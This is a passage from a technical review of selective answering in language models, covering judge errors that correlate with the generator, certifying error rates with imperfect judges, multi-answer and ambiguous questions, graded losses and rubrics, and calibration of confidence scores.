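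Suppose a different judge fails 50 of 1,000 accepted answers. The Clopper–Pearson method certifies, with 95% confidence, that the measured error rate is at most 6.3%. But if the judge passed 40 wrong answers and failed 10 right ones, the accepted answers contain 50 + 40 − 10 = 80 errors, a rate of 8%. The true error rate equals the measured rate plus the share of accepted answers that were wrong but passed, minus the share that were right but failed. Because the second share could be zero, a certified limit of 6.3% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 6.3% plus the first share.

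Random label flips usually make a certificate safer, because most accepted answers are right. If 50 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and 10% of the labels flip, about 95 right answers are counted as wrong, while only 5 wrong answers are counted as right. The measured error rate rises from 5% to 14%, and the operator has to set a stricter threshold.

Several experiments from 2026 confirm this. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, and violations of the risk limit fell from 11% to zero. *IntroConformal* certifies claims that a model makes about images, with a risk target of 10%. Flipping 15% of the labels raised abstention from 25% to 77% and lowered the true risk from 5.4% to below 0.1%. *SCOPE*, which certifies LLM judges' choices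 between two responses, reports the same pattern with up to 20% of the labels flipped.

These results are reassuring about careless mistakes, though the loss of coverage is severe. They provide little evidence about the effect of an actual judge's errors, which tend to concentrate on particular kinds of answers. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic errors could make the threshold too permissive.

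### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A guarantee is most at risk when the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. If both have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge may mark that answer correct. The generator is also likely to be confident in it, so raising the confidence threshold does not remove it.

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. In 40 cases the judge shares the mistake and the generator is very confident. The judge catches the other 60 errors, most of which have low confidence. It never fails a right answer. As the threshold rises, the results might be:

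| Answers accepted | Shared errors, passed | Other errors, caught | Measured error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 600 | 40 | 12 | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| 400 | 40 | 2 | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Withholding 600 answers cuts the measured error rate to one-twelfth but slightly raises the true rate. The confidence score also looks excellent, because it ranks the shared mistakes near the top and the judge marks them correct. An audit of the judge on all 1,000 answers would show that it catches 60% of the errors, but it catches only 2 of the 42 errors among the 400 accepted answers.

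Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced a match one third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

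Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider. Models better than the judge tended to score below their true accuracy, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge's answer was wrong. Using a stronger judge from another company should therefore help, but it does not guarantee that the remaining errors are independent.

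Those judges had no reference answers, so the results probably overstate the danger for judges that have them. A judge given "Canberra" as the reference only has to recognize that "Sydney" is a different answer. But *Judging Against the Reference* shows that a judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference, and it is most likely to do so on questions where it shares the generator's misconception.

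### Certifying with an imperfect judge

An operator can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on a small set of hand-labelled answers. SGen does this by bounding each term in the identity. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a related test for certifying that a model's error rate is below a limit α. It needs two figures: the share *d* of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share *f* of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the true error rate is exactly α, the judge should flag a share

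*f* + (*d* − *f*)α

of all answers. With *d* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05 and α = 0.10, this is 13.5%. If the judge flags clearly fewer answers than that, the model's error rate is below 10%.

How much fewer depends on how well the operator knows *d* and *f*. Suppose the estimates come from 200 hand-labelled answers, 20 of them wrong, and the judge then labels another 10,000. To keep the chance of certifying a model that misses the limit to at most 5%, Feng and colleagues' formula requires the judge to flag fewer than 10.8% of answers, which corresponds to a true error rate of about 6.8%. If the operator knew *d* and *f* exactly, a model with an error rate of 9.3% could pass. A similar test on the 200 hand labels alone would require an error rate of about 6.5%, so the judge's 10,000 labels make almost no difference in this example. Most of the safety margin comes from uncertainty about *f*, which only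 more hand labels can reduce.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on datasets about harmful text and also found a large gap between estimated and exactly known judge error rates. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative that uses hand labels to correct the judge's average without modelling *d* and *f*, was often better at certifying good models. Feng and colleagues' test has the advantage of showing what kinds of errors the judge makes and whether a different judge would help.

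In selective generation, the operator has to estimate these rates on the accepted answers, because a judge that catches 60% of all errors may catch only 5% of the confident ones, as in the invented example. The estimates also apply to only one generator and one judge, and Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair separately.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies selective prediction to the judge, which can look up evidence or decline to give a verdict. A threshold calibrated on trusted labels limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give. The answers it declines to judge still need labels from another source. They are probably harder than the rest, so leaving them out would make the generator's error rate look too low.

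Wrong answers that pass the judge can undermine a guarantee, so hand-checking is most useful on answers the system accepted and the judge passed. If people check 300 of these at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the passed answers are wrong. Such errors would then add at most 1 percentage point to the certified error rate. The checkers need to look up the facts, since comparing each answer with the same reference could repeat an error in the reference.

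## Questions with several valid answers and answers that are partly correct

Reject-option theory would have two problems even with perfect labels. Chow's rule treats a spread-out posterior as a sign of likely error, but a model's probabilities can also be spread out because a question has several right answers. A reply can also be partly right and partly wrong, so even a flawless judge has to know how much each fault matters.

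### The chance of being right when several answers are valid

Suppose a user asks a model to name one of the Great Lakes. The model gives each of the five lakes a probability of 0.19, and gives the remaining 0.05 to Lake Champlain, which is not one of them. Another user asks which Great Lake is the deepest, and the model, which has no idea, produces the same probabilities:

| | "Name one of the Great Lakes" | "Which Great Lake is the deepest?" |
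|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.79) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is right | 0.95 | 0.19 |

With *c* = 0.25, Chow's rule abstains on both questions, although the first is safe to answer. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because "Erie" and "Huron" have different meanings.

Let *A*(*x*) be the acceptable set for the question *x*. If the system samples its answer from the model, then

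P(right | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), summing over every *y* in *A*(*x*).

If the system samples its answer, the probability that the answer is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of all answers in the acceptable set *A*(*x*). In classification, this set contains one label, so the sum has a single term and can never exceed the top posterior. With five valid answers that each have probability 0.19, the sum is 0.95. If the system always gives the same answer, the relevant probability is that of this answer belonging to *A*(*x*). Chow's rule works with either probability in place of the top posterior, but someone has to estimate it, and many confidence scores measure only how spread out the answers are.

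### Open, ambiguous and disputed questions

A question can have more than one defensible answer for different reasons, which call for different replies:

| Kind of question | Example | Why the answers differ | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer | "Name one of the Great Lakes" | The question accepts any of them | Any valid answer |
| Ambiguous | "When did the series The Office end?" | The British and American series ended in different years | Ask which one, or say which one the answer is about |
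| Disputed | "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" | The evidence conflicts | Explain the disagreement |

The second example comes from *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), and the third from a dataset used in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026).

The acceptable answers to an ambiguous question depend on what the person asking means. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means the American series, and the system's answer, 2013, has a 90% chance of being right for that series. The chance that the answer tells the user what they wanted to know is then only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. With *c* = 0.25, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, so it should answer if any reading counts but abstain if the answer has to match the user's meaning.

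Asking the user which series they mean may be better than abstaining or answering straight away. If the system would be right 80% of the time about the British series, asking first leads to a right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. If the extra question adds a loss of 0.05 for the user, the expected loss is 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.18, compared with 0.25 for abstaining and 0.37 for answering straight away. Chow's theory can accommodate this third option, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that current models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

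### Early tests

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separated uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. If *d* is a possible reading of the question *q*, the probability of an answer *a* is

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *d*) · *P*(*d* | *q*), summing over the readings.

PaLM wrote out a reading of each question before answering it. One confidence score was the sequence probability, and another was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the greedy answer. The table shows how many questions PaLM could answer while keeping 80% accuracy. AmbigQA is a set of search queries for which annotators wrote out the possible readings.

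| Questions | What counts as right | Sequence probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous search queries | The stored answer | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| AmbigQA | The answer to any reading | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| AmbigQA | The answer to the reading closest to the model's own | 12.4% | 20.6% |

The definition of a right answer can matter more than the choice of score. On questions whose answers change over time, using the stricter definition cut the agreement score's coverage from 13.5% to 2.4%. Cole and colleagues also tried to predict which questions were ambiguous, but their best method was right 58% of the time, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

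Agreement among samples worked fairly well here, even though it would fail on the Great Lakes question. This is probably because a model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, so its samples agree. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) noticed this behaviour in *MAQA* and built a dataset of 2,042 clear questions that each have more than one answer, such as who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent".

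Yang, Yoo and Lee found that as the number of right answers grew, the highest token probability fell while the sum of the five highest stayed about the same, because the models were dividing their probability among valid answers. On questions about world knowledge, the average AUROC of token entropy was 0.75 for single-answer questions and 0.68 for multi-answer ones, while the AUROC of agreement among samples fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. But they always asked for the complete list of answers. Two complete lists of the Great Lakes agree perfectly, whereas a model asked twice for a single lake may answer "Erie" and then "Huron", so the result for agreement is weak evidence about questions that ask for one answer.

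### The Illusion of Certainty

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They rewrote 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA to request one answer. They estimated a "true" distribution *p*\* over the right answers by counting how often Wikipedia supports each one. For a question requesting the name of a princess in the film "Frozen", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so *p*\* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.

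They define the model's lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, as the distance from *p*\* to the model's distribution *p* over meanings:

KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*\*(*y*) · ln(*p*\*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)).

With only one right answer, the uncertainty is −ln of the probability that the model gives that answer. Entropy is then informative, because if no answer has a probability above 0.19, neither does the right one, and the uncertainty is at least −ln 0.19, or 1.66. Low entropy does not guarantee low uncertainty, but confident mistakes must be rare in a model that performs well on average.

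Neither argument holds when several answers are right. For any distribution the model produces over *K* answers, *p*\* could be identical to it, making the uncertainty zero, or at least ln *K* away from it. A score computed from the model's distribution alone can't be used to distinguish these cases, or the two Great Lakes questions.

The experiments measured how often the question with the higher uncertainty score was also the one with the higher true uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues treat as having one right answer per question. It scored 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA. Probes of the models' internal activations did little better, reaching at most 0.65 on MAQA. Larger versions of the Gemma 3 model made semantic entropy more informative on TriviaQA but less informative on MAQA:

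| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 |

When a small model gives varied answers, it often hasn't learned any of the right ones. A larger model is more likely to vary its answers because it has learned several right ones, so this problem may grow as models improve.

However, distance from Wikipedia's frequencies is a poor guide to whether an answer is acceptable. A model that always names Elsa is always right, yet its uncertainty by this measure is about 0.9 if Anna gets the minimum probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to missing answers. A model that names Elsa a third of the time, Anna a sixth of the time and a wrong character half the time has an uncertainty of only about 0.7. The near-chance results therefore don't show that the scores are useless for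 deciding when to abstain.

### What happens when any valid answer counts

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the reject-option problem, using 539 sets of three related questions they wrote. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several valid answers, and a reply that matches any of them counts as right. The third is too vague to answer without clarification, so a reply counts as right only if it asks for clarification.

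They tested 16 scores on five models. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the averages for three of the scores:

| Confidence score | One right answer | Any of several answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
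| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores became less useful when several answers were valid, but they remained better than rejecting at random. Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value, a much milder failure than the results of Tomov and colleagues suggest. Questions with several valid answers and vague questions caused opposite errors. When several answers were valid, the models looked less certain than they should, because each of *N* equally likely answers has a probability of only 1/*N*. On vague questions, the models consistently answered one reading, so they looked too certain. Raising or lowering the threshold for all questions together cannot correct both errors.

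One possible remedy is to ask the model a second question about its answer, such as whether Lake Erie is one of the Great Lakes, to estimate the chance that the answer is among the acceptable ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that the number of other valid answers has little effect on such checks. However, the stated-confidence score in the table, which the model also gives after answering, had the largest drop of all 16. It remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama-3.3-70B, so this remedy probably depends on a capable model.

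Another approach is to estimate whether a question is ambiguous and interpret the confidence score accordingly. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions, and weighted them by the estimated chance that the question was ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76. When they combined six uncertainty scores, the ratio rose only from 0.79 to 0.80.

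The estimator was trained on yes-or-no ambiguity labels, which for TriviaQA came from a Qwen model. Combining semantic entropy with these labels instead of the estimates gave only 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also contain information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity, because it draws on other features of the sampled answers.

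Their disputed questions show how much results can depend on the acceptable set. They counted both "yes" and "no" as right, so all five models scored 100% on these questions. Knowing which questions were disputed raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.09 to 0.97, because it identified the questions on which no answer could be marked wrong. Under this acceptable set, a system would have no reason to abstain on a disputed question, even if its one-sided answer misled the user.

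Nahum and colleagues measure a question's ambiguity without generating any answers. A model lists possible clarifications of the question, and the semantic entropy of this list is the measure. Averaged over three datasets, this method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that also answer each clarification, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. It is still not very accurate, and it does not address clear questions with several valid answers.

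### Replacing right and wrong with a graded loss

Scoring partly correct answers requires a loss that can take values between 0 and 1. The rule is then the same as Wang and Holmes's, which is to find the reply with the lowest expected loss and answer if that loss is at most *c*.

Suppose the best reply has a 60% chance of being entirely right, a 30% chance of containing a minor error and a 10% chance of being wholly wrong. If a minor error has a loss of *h*, the expected loss is 0.3*h* + 0.1. If abstaining has a loss of *c* = 0.25, the system should answer when *h* is at most 0.5. The decision depends on how bad a minor error is, so better probabilities alone would not determine it.

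Two sensible losses can lead to opposite decisions about whether to abstain. Suppose someone asks for Charles Darwin's full date and town of birth (12 February 1809, Shrewsbury). If the system abstains, a librarian looks up the answer, and the system incurs a loss of *c* = 0.5. If it answers, one possible loss is the share of the four requested details (day, month, year and town) that are missing or wrong. Another is 1 if the reply contains any false statement and 0 otherwise.

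| Reply | Loss for missing or wrong details | Loss for any false statement |
|---|---|---|
| "In England, early in the nineteenth century" | 1: abstain | 0: answer |
| "On 21 February 1809, in Shrewsbury" | 0.25: answer | 1: abstain |

The first loss suits a reader who wants as much of the information as possible, while the second suits a publisher who will print the reply unchecked. Two judges could therefore agree on whether each statement in both replies is correct and still disagree about which reply to withhold.

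A graded loss also makes selective risk harder to interpret. A risk of 0.10 could mean that one answer in ten is completely wrong, or that every answer has a small fault.

### Credit for less detailed answers

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed GRANOLA, a way of grading short answers at several levels of detail. For the question of where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the accepted answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England", from most to least specific. An answer is counted as accurate if it matches any level, and a match at the *i*-th level scores e^(−λ(*i* − 1)) for informativeness. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero for informativeness.

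The researchers used a language model and short descriptions from Wikidata to create such lists for 12,452 questions. They also introduced DRAG, which samples several answers and states what they have in common. If the samples give three different dates in 1958, DRAG answers "1958". With PaLM 2-M, both DRAG and methods that let the model say "I don't know" reduced errors from 50% to between 35% and 37%. DRAG abstained on 7% of the questions and gave correct but less detailed answers to 20%. The other methods abstained on about 20% and gave correct but less detailed answers to about 5%. A system can therefore give a safe, less specific answer to many questions it would otherwise decline. Selective Abstraction later applied a similar idea to individual claims in longer texts.

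Yona and colleagues let the evaluator choose λ, and the choice can change which answer is best. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of naming Fiona Lewis's town correctly and a 95% chance of being right with "England". At λ = 0.2, "England" has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64, which is higher than the town's 0.50. At λ = 0.5, its expected score falls to 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.35, so the model should name the town. Informativeness alone never favours abstaining, because it doesn't penalise wrong answers. Accuracy gives "England" full credit, so it favours vague answers.

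Someone also has to decide when an answer is too vague to accept. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the added answers were true, but 6% of cases included a trivial one, such as "a music label" for the question of which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. Vague answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace just because a person's name sounds Russian.

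### Rubrics

Scoring longer replies takes more than one scale of detail. A rubric lists criteria, such as "names the right drug" or "mentions the main side effect", and adds up the points for those a reply meets. This makes the loss explicit, but the weights can favour a wrong reply over a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two replies about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong reply with a heading and a friendly closing beats a correct reply that names Paris. If correctness, the heading and the closing were the only criteria, the correct reply would have a loss of 0.67 and the wrong one 0.33. A system with *c* = 0.5 would then withhold the correct reply and show the wrong one. Overlapping criteria also distort the score by rewarding the same point several times.

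Rubrics also have to distinguish omissions from errors. On some of its scales, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for meeting a criterion, 0.5 for partial success, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. These scores imply a confidence threshold for including an item. If a model has a probability *p* of getting the item right, including it earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than omitting it when *p* is greater than one third. If a vaguer statement would earn 0.5 for certain, the detailed version is worth including only when *p* is greater than two thirds.

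A threshold of one third seems low for medical information, where an error could do much more harm than an omission. The score also can't fall below zero, so once a reply's total reaches zero, further errors don't lower it. A rubric that works well for comparing models may therefore be a poor guide to when they should abstain.

The weights are often a matter of judgement. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a panel adapted the criteria and weights of a national framework for Korean writing. The resulting rubric gives 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. Another panel could reasonably give content more weight than expression, which might change which essays score best.

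### Who decides what is acceptable and what it costs

Each remedy leaves somebody with a decision that the theory does not make:

| Remedy | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|
| List every valid answer | Which answers belong on the list, and what to do when nobody can complete it |
| Check whether one particular answer is valid | What standard the checker should apply |
| Ask the user for clarification | Which readings are plausible enough to ask about, and what the interruption costs |
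| Accept both sides of a dispute | When a disagreement is serious enough to count as a dispute |
| Give credit for less detailed answers | How quickly credit should fall as answers become vaguer |
| Grade with a rubric | Which criteria to include, and how to weigh errors against omissions |

Experts can often decide which answers are acceptable by checking the facts, at least when the question is clear. The loss depends on what the answer is for, so it makes sense for the operator to set it before calibrating the system, based on users' needs. But dataset builders usually make both choices, without knowing how anyone will use the answers.

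Certified selection can still work once someone has chosen the loss. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires right-or-wrong labels, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to any loss between 0 and 1. If 200 accepted calibration answers have an average loss of 0.10 at a threshold chosen in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average loss of accepted answers is at most about 0.19. Depending on the rubric, that bound could allow 19% of the answers to be dangerously wrong or most of them to lack a minor detail.

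## Whether each input has a usable probability of being answered correctly

Choosing a loss settles what an error costs, but Chow's rule also needs the probability that the answer is correct. For text, the single number that a classifier's posterior provides splits into three. Suppose a model replies "It is Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia:

| Quantity | Invented value | What it measures |
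|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.08 | How often the model would write exactly "It is Sydney" |
| Probability of the meaning | 0.70 | How often it would name Sydney in any wording |
| Probability of being correct | 0.40 | How often answers like this one are right |

Only the third can replace the posterior in Chow's rule. With *c* = 0.5, a system that used the second would answer, although it should abstain. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that a meaning's share of the samples equals the model's belief in it. Even if this assumption holds, the belief may not match the facts.

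Chow's posterior can be a real frequency for a single input, because the same smudged character may have been a 4 on one cheque and a 9 on another. A clear factual question has a fixed correct answer, so if the generator always gives the same answer, it is either always right or always wrong. A generator that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, is wrong every time. A probability between 0 and 1 comes from averaging over questions that have something in common, such as a confidence score, or over several sampled answers to one question.

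### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a 52-billion-parameter model answer questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model assigns to "True" P(True). Because the verdict is a single token, computing this score doesn't require adding up the probabilities of different wordings. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved its calibration, not its ranking of answers.

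For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found that a similar score had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.40 for sequence probability. For GPT-3, the score's AUROC was only 0.48, slightly worse than random, compared with 0.41 for sequence probability.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested such self-checks on five small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 and lowered its AURC from 0.364 to 0.143. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, while TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's from 0.614 to 0.494. Self-checks may catch reasoning errors, but a model that has learned a misconception will probably approve it again.

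Both tests were multiple-choice, so they provide only indirect evidence about free text. The ARC-Challenge gain looks large partly because the baseline, length-normalized probability, was barely better than chance. Without length normalization, the probability score was often the better choice on TruthfulQA, and it needs no second pass through the model.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, before answering, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia. A predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.61 on a story-completion task, compared with 0.85 when the training data included that task.

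P(IK) can be high even when the model has no relevant knowledge. If someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random is right about three times in four. The name P(IK) is misleading here, but about 0.75 is still the right probability to use in Chow's rule.

### Stated confidence

An operator can also ask the model for a percentage, which works even when its token probabilities are hidden. The Brier score evaluates such statements by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is

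*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time.

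This comparison makes the miscalibration look worse than it is, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Such a model with accuracy *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's score still shows serious miscalibration.

Some stronger models are also overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions from evidence, reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

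Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high, although they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. The selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing conjectures with high estimates favours those whose chances were overestimated.

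### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes of models' internal activations and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows the prediction–rejection ratio (0 for random rejection, 1 for a perfect ranking) of one of the better probes for Llama-3.1-8B, using AlignScore to measure correctness:

| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
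|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat sequence probability only on familiar data. When an LLM judge measured correctness instead, the decline from the first row to the fifth was milder, from 0.68 to 0.45. Probes trained on the new data worked well again, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relationship between activations and correctness had changed, so an operator cannot fit a probe once and rely on it everywhere.

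### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are fairly well calibrated over meanings without a probe, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation. Suppose that when 70% of a model's sampled answers share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from that meaning in all such cases. Pretraining should already have made an improvement this simple, provided the model can tell before it writes the first word how its answers will divide among meanings.

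This account predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, since they may be unable to predict which answer the reasoning will reach. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. The results of more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely matched these predictions. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when many samples gave other answers.

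Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and assistant versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Assistant training and the chat format together raised this error by 15.8 percentage points on average, though accuracy also improved. The error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 for Gemma 3 4B.

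The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. The usual right-or-wrong reward does not discourage false certainty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the common remedy of adding a proper scoring rule for stated confidence to the reward.

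Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that simply raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

### When a ranking is enough

Overconfidence does not worsen a risk–coverage curve if better answers still rank higher, and an operator with a target error rate can certify a threshold for any confidence score.

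An operator who derives the answering threshold from the loss for abstaining needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose abstaining has a loss of *c* = 0.10, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has none, so Chow's threshold is 0.90. A model that states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time would answer, with an expected loss of 0.18, which is higher than the 0.10 for abstaining.

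*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses labelled answers to learn a map from stated confidence to the probability of being correct, then applies the threshold to the corrected number. In the example, the map would turn 98% into 82%, and the system would abstain. But if the model states 98% for almost every answer, the system will answer either almost everything or almost nothing.

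### Averages and individual questions

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the average accuracy of the answers that receive it. Suppose history and chemistry questions are equally common, and every answer has a score of 0.80. The history answers are right 95% of the time and the chemistry answers 65% of the time, so the score is calibrated overall. If abstaining has a loss of *c* = 0.25, the system answers everything, at an average loss of 0.20. Answering only the history questions would reduce the average loss to (0.05 + 0.25)/2 = 0.15.

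Calibrating separately for each subject solves this problem, but it recurs within a subject such as chemistry, which has easier and harder topics. Dividing the questions further eventually leaves one question per group, and a single label provides little evidence about a probability.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a lower limit on the average width of confidence intervals for the probability that an answer is right, when the intervals must be valid without any assumptions about the data. If every answer has an 80% chance of being right, Barber's formula implies that 90% intervals must be at least 0.75 wide on average, however many labelled answers the method has.

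Because each question appears only once, the labels look the same whether every answer has an 80% chance of being right or four fifths of the answers are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong. The interval has to allow for both possibilities. For factual questions and a fixed generator, the second description is more accurate.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves similar limits for predictions of numerical outcomes. In its example, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each individual requires infinitely wide prediction intervals. Guaranteeing 95% for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is essentially as hard as guaranteeing 99.5% overall, because all the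 errors might fall in one such group.

These proofs assume that inputs never repeat exactly. Questions sometimes repeat, so the results do not strictly apply to text, but most long questions are new enough to raise the same difficulty. Smoothness assumptions, such as that similar questions have similar chances of being answered correctly, can help. So can limiting the guarantee to groups chosen in advance.

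*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* takes the second approach. In one experiment on ARC-Challenge, the researchers calibrated thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold for all questions, and in none with a separate threshold for each difficulty level.

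Defining difficulty with the same score as the threshold may have exaggerated the problem. When difficulty was defined with another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2%.

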